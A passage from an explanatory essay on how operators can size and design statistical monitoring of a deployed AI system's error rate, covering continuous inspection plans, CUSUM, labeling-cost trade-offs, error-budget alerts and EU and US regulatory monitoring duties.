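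Dodge's original plan never requires anyone to stop the process. If 20% of outputs were wrong, the reviewers would almost never find 50 correct ones in a row, so they would try to read nearly every output. A later US military standard, MIL-STD-1235C, limits each period of full checking. When inspectors reach the limit, they suspend inspection and someone has to correct the process. With a limit of 500 outputs, a healthy system would reach it about once in six years, and a system with a doubled error rate would reach it after four and a half days on average. A CUSUM with 545 random labels a day and equally rare false alarms would detect the doubling in less than two days. Dodge's plan is a poor alarm because the reviewers restart their count after every error and lose most of the evidence.

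Dodge's main aim was to limit the share of defects that reach the customer, rather than to raise an alarm. If reviewers correct every error they find before the user sees it, and the error rate is constant, the plan with i = 50 and f = 0.4% lets through at most 6.4% wrong outputs, whatever that rate is. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that a limit still exists when the error rate varies, but it is higher. By the formula in Hryniewicz's review, it is (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i), or 83% here, which is too high to offer useful protection. This worst case requires an adversary who knows when the reviewers are sampling and makes errors only then.

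Later designers replaced the simple counting rules with cumulative scores. Bourke's 2002 plan uses one CUSUM to determine when to start full checking and another to determine when to end it. In his examples, reviewers switched between sampling and full checking much less often than under Dodge's plans with the same limit on outgoing defects. Bourke's plan would be close to what an AI operator needs if it had a third threshold to trigger a rollback or suspension.

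### The cheapest number of labels

All these plans leave open how many labels to buy in normal times. A simple cost calculation gives a first answer. Let n be the number of labels a day and c the price of each, so labeling costs cn a day. If detection takes K labels, the delay is K/n days. If a day's delay costs H and harmful rises occur r times a day on average, delays cost rHK/n a day. The total is

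cn + rHK/n.

The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where they are equal, which gives

n = √(rKH/c).

In the running example, a day's delay means 1,000 extra errors. At $5 per error, H is $5,000. A label costs $2, and a harmful rise occurs once every 90 days. These prices and the frequency are invented for illustration, and an operator has to supply real ones. If a CUSUM needs 520 labels to detect a doubling, the cheapest sampling rate is √(520 × 5,000 / (90 × 2)), or about 120 labels a day.

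| Labels a day | Average delay | Labeling cost per day | Delay cost per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17 days | $60 | $963 | $1,023 |
| 60 | 8.7 days | $120 | $481 | $601 |
| 120 | 4.3 days | $240 | $241 | $481 |
| 200 | 2.6 days | $400 | $144 | $544 |
| 400 | 1.3 days | $800 | $72 | $872 |

The total cost changes slowly near the minimum. Buying half or twice the ideal number of labels raises it by only 25%, and buying 200, as in the running example, raises it by 13%. This helps because few operators know how often harmful rises occur. If harmful rises occurred once a year instead of every 90 days, the ideal number of labels would be about 60.

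Because of the square root, large differences in harm lead to only moderate differences in labeling. If each error cost $50, the operator should buy 380 labels a day, about three times as many. The number would be the same if, instead, the system produced ten times as many outputs, whereas a fixed-percentage rule would require ten times as many labels. Aiming to detect a smaller rise changes the number only slightly. A rise to 3% does half as much damage a day but takes about 2.6 times as many labels to detect, so the ideal number is about 140 a day.

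The calculation leaves out false alarms. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan published a fuller model for control charts, now called economic design. It includes the costs of sampling, looking for a fault that isn't there, finding and fixing a real one, and producing bad items in the meantime. The user chooses the sample size, the time between samples and the control limits together to minimize the total cost. The square-root rule is a simplified version in which the threshold is already fixed.

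An operator can set the threshold by comparing the savings from faster detection with the cost of extra false alarms. At 120 labels a day, the CUSUM in this example gives a false alarm about every 208 days. Lowering the threshold until false alarms come every 21 days would cut the detection delay by about 2.2 days and save $121 a day. The change is worthwhile if a false alarm costs less than about $2,800. Having two engineers spend an afternoon on each alarm costs less than that, but suspending the system for a day probably costs more. A graded response therefore justifies a more sensitive monitor than an automatic stop does.

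The square-root rule also leaves out repair time, because repair time adds the same cost however many labels the operator buys. But it can matter more than the labels. Under the assumed prices, each day between the alarm and the fix costs $56 per day of operation, averaged over the year. A faster rollback procedure that saves a day and costs less than $56 per day of operation is a better purchase than increasing labels from 120 to 200 a day, which costs $160 a day and saves $96.

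According to Hryniewicz, if the error rate is constant and known, the cheapest policy is to check either every item or none. Checking every item saves money only when the error rate is above a break-even rate, which is the cost of a check divided by the saving from catching an error. With $2 checks and $5 errors, the break-even rate is 40%, so these outputs aren't worth checking just to catch mistakes. The labels are worth buying only because the error rate may change. If an error cost $70, the break-even rate would be 2.9%. It would then make sense to check a sample while the error rate is at its normal 2%, and to hold back and check every answer once a rise to 4% is confirmed, if the operator could find the reviewers.

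### Error-budget alerts

Engineers who keep websites running use a similar graded response. They set a target, such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days, and call the failures it allows the error budget. The burn rate is how fast failures use up that budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10, it lasts three days.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, or targets) recommends combining several alerts. If errors are using up the budget quickly, an alert pages an engineer immediately. If they are using it up slowly, an alert opens a ticket for the next working day. Each alert fires only when the burn rate, the speed at which errors use up the budget, is high over both a long and a short window. The long window shows that the problem is serious, and the short window shows that it is still happening. The last column below applies these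 alerts to an AI system with a tolerable error rate of 3%, which gives a monthly budget of 45,000 wrong answers.

| Long and short window | Burn rate | Response | Error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour and 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page | 43% |
| 6 hours and 30 minutes | 6 | Page | 18% |
| 24 hours and 2 hours | 3 | Ticket | 9% |
| 3 days and 6 hours | 1 | Ticket | 3% |

Only the slowest alert can detect a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4%, and it needs the same 600 labels as a three-day audit, so it is no faster. The fast alerts don't work with human labels because reviewers label fewer than one output every five minutes. Google describes the same difficulty for services with little traffic. At ten requests an hour and a 99.9% success target, one failure uses 13.9% of the month's error budget. Google's suggestions include sending artificial requests, but these can hide a real problem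 if they keep succeeding while users' requests fail.

Error budgets fit failures that software can detect in every output, such as empty answers or malformed code, but these failures need their own target. If half of all answers suddenly became malformed, an alert based on the 3% budget would page someone only after about 52 minutes. With a separate 0.1% budget for malformed answers, the page would go out in less than two minutes. In Google's extreme example of a loose target, 90%, the one-hour page could never go off because even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour.

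The short window is worth using for human labels too. After a CUSUM raises an alarm at 4.9, its score takes about four days to fall back to zero, even if the problem has already ended. The team can draw a fresh sample to check whether the problem is continuing.

### What the rules require

EU law requires providers of AI systems classified as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, to monitor them after release. Under the current text of *Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the monitoring system must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers must follow a written plan and actively and systematically collect and analyze data on the AI system's performance throughout its life. The article doesn't set a sample size, a maximum detection delay or a false-alarm rate.

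In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to August 2, 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains the monitoring article. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly treats monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since August 2, 2026 for one group of products. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply yet, so it is unclear how much a provider has to do until they apply.

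The amendment also loosened the rules on method. Under the original Act, the European Commission was to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Parliament and Council explain that providers should be free to design monitoring that suits their own organization. Guidance on reporting serious incidents is also late. The Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still lists the final version as unpublished.

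Dolin and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software call for prospective, statistically valid monitoring of performance in actual use. They mention no required sample size or delay. Practice appears to fall well short of this, since a review of reporting gaps found surveillance plans for only 9% of registered tools. But some makers may have plans that they didn't publish.

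The agency also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023 and found many entries missing, inaccurate or vague. Even if the reports were complete, they would be as poor a measure of the error rate as users' complaints are.

Commercial guidance is no more specific. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends control charts and change detection but leaves customers to set the thresholds.

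### Should regulators set a number?

Dolin and colleagues want formal statistical tests to become standard in healthcare. They propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a loss of performance larger than a stated margin, and then for which patient groups the loss affects. The hospital would collect targeted labels and recalibrate the model only after these tests. They argue against letting the model keep retraining itself on new data, because it can follow random noise and lose accuracy unnoticed, and because auditors need to know which version produced a result. Formal tests have an advantage over occasional manual checks because they leave a record that others can reproduce.

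The case against requiring a specific number, as distinct from requiring a test, is strong. Detecting a doubling of the error rate within 3.3 days takes 200 labels a day for a system with a baseline rate of 2%, and about 20,000 for one with a rate of 0.02%. A single rule would therefore be either unaffordable for the second system or too lax to be useful for the first. A fixed requirement for the overall error rate could also draw reviewers away from the small groups where a fault does the most harm, and operators under pressure to meet a limit could define errors more narrowly. Dolin and colleagues themselves concede that nobody can minimize false alarms, delay and labeling costs while also watching every subgroup closely, and that each user has to choose a balance and state it openly. ISO similarly writes that choosing a sampling plan takes experience, judgment and knowledge of the product.

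Yet because the duty sets no figures, a provider could satisfy it on paper by labeling 20 outputs a week, analyzing them systematically and describing this in a plan. With the CUSUM from the running example, the provider would take about six months to detect a doubling of the error rate. By then the system would have given some 180,000 extra wrong answers.

Regulators could avoid both problems by requiring providers to calculate and disclose their own figures. For each plan, a provider would have to state the smallest rise in the error rate the plan is designed to detect, the average delay before an alarm, the chance of a false alarm within a year, and who does what after an alarm. For the cheapest plan in the table, the provider would report a doubling from 2% to 4%, an average delay of 4.3 days, and about an 83% chance of a false alarm within a year. A regulator could then ask whether 4,300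 extra wrong answers are acceptable for that use, and check the promised false-alarm rate against the provider's records.
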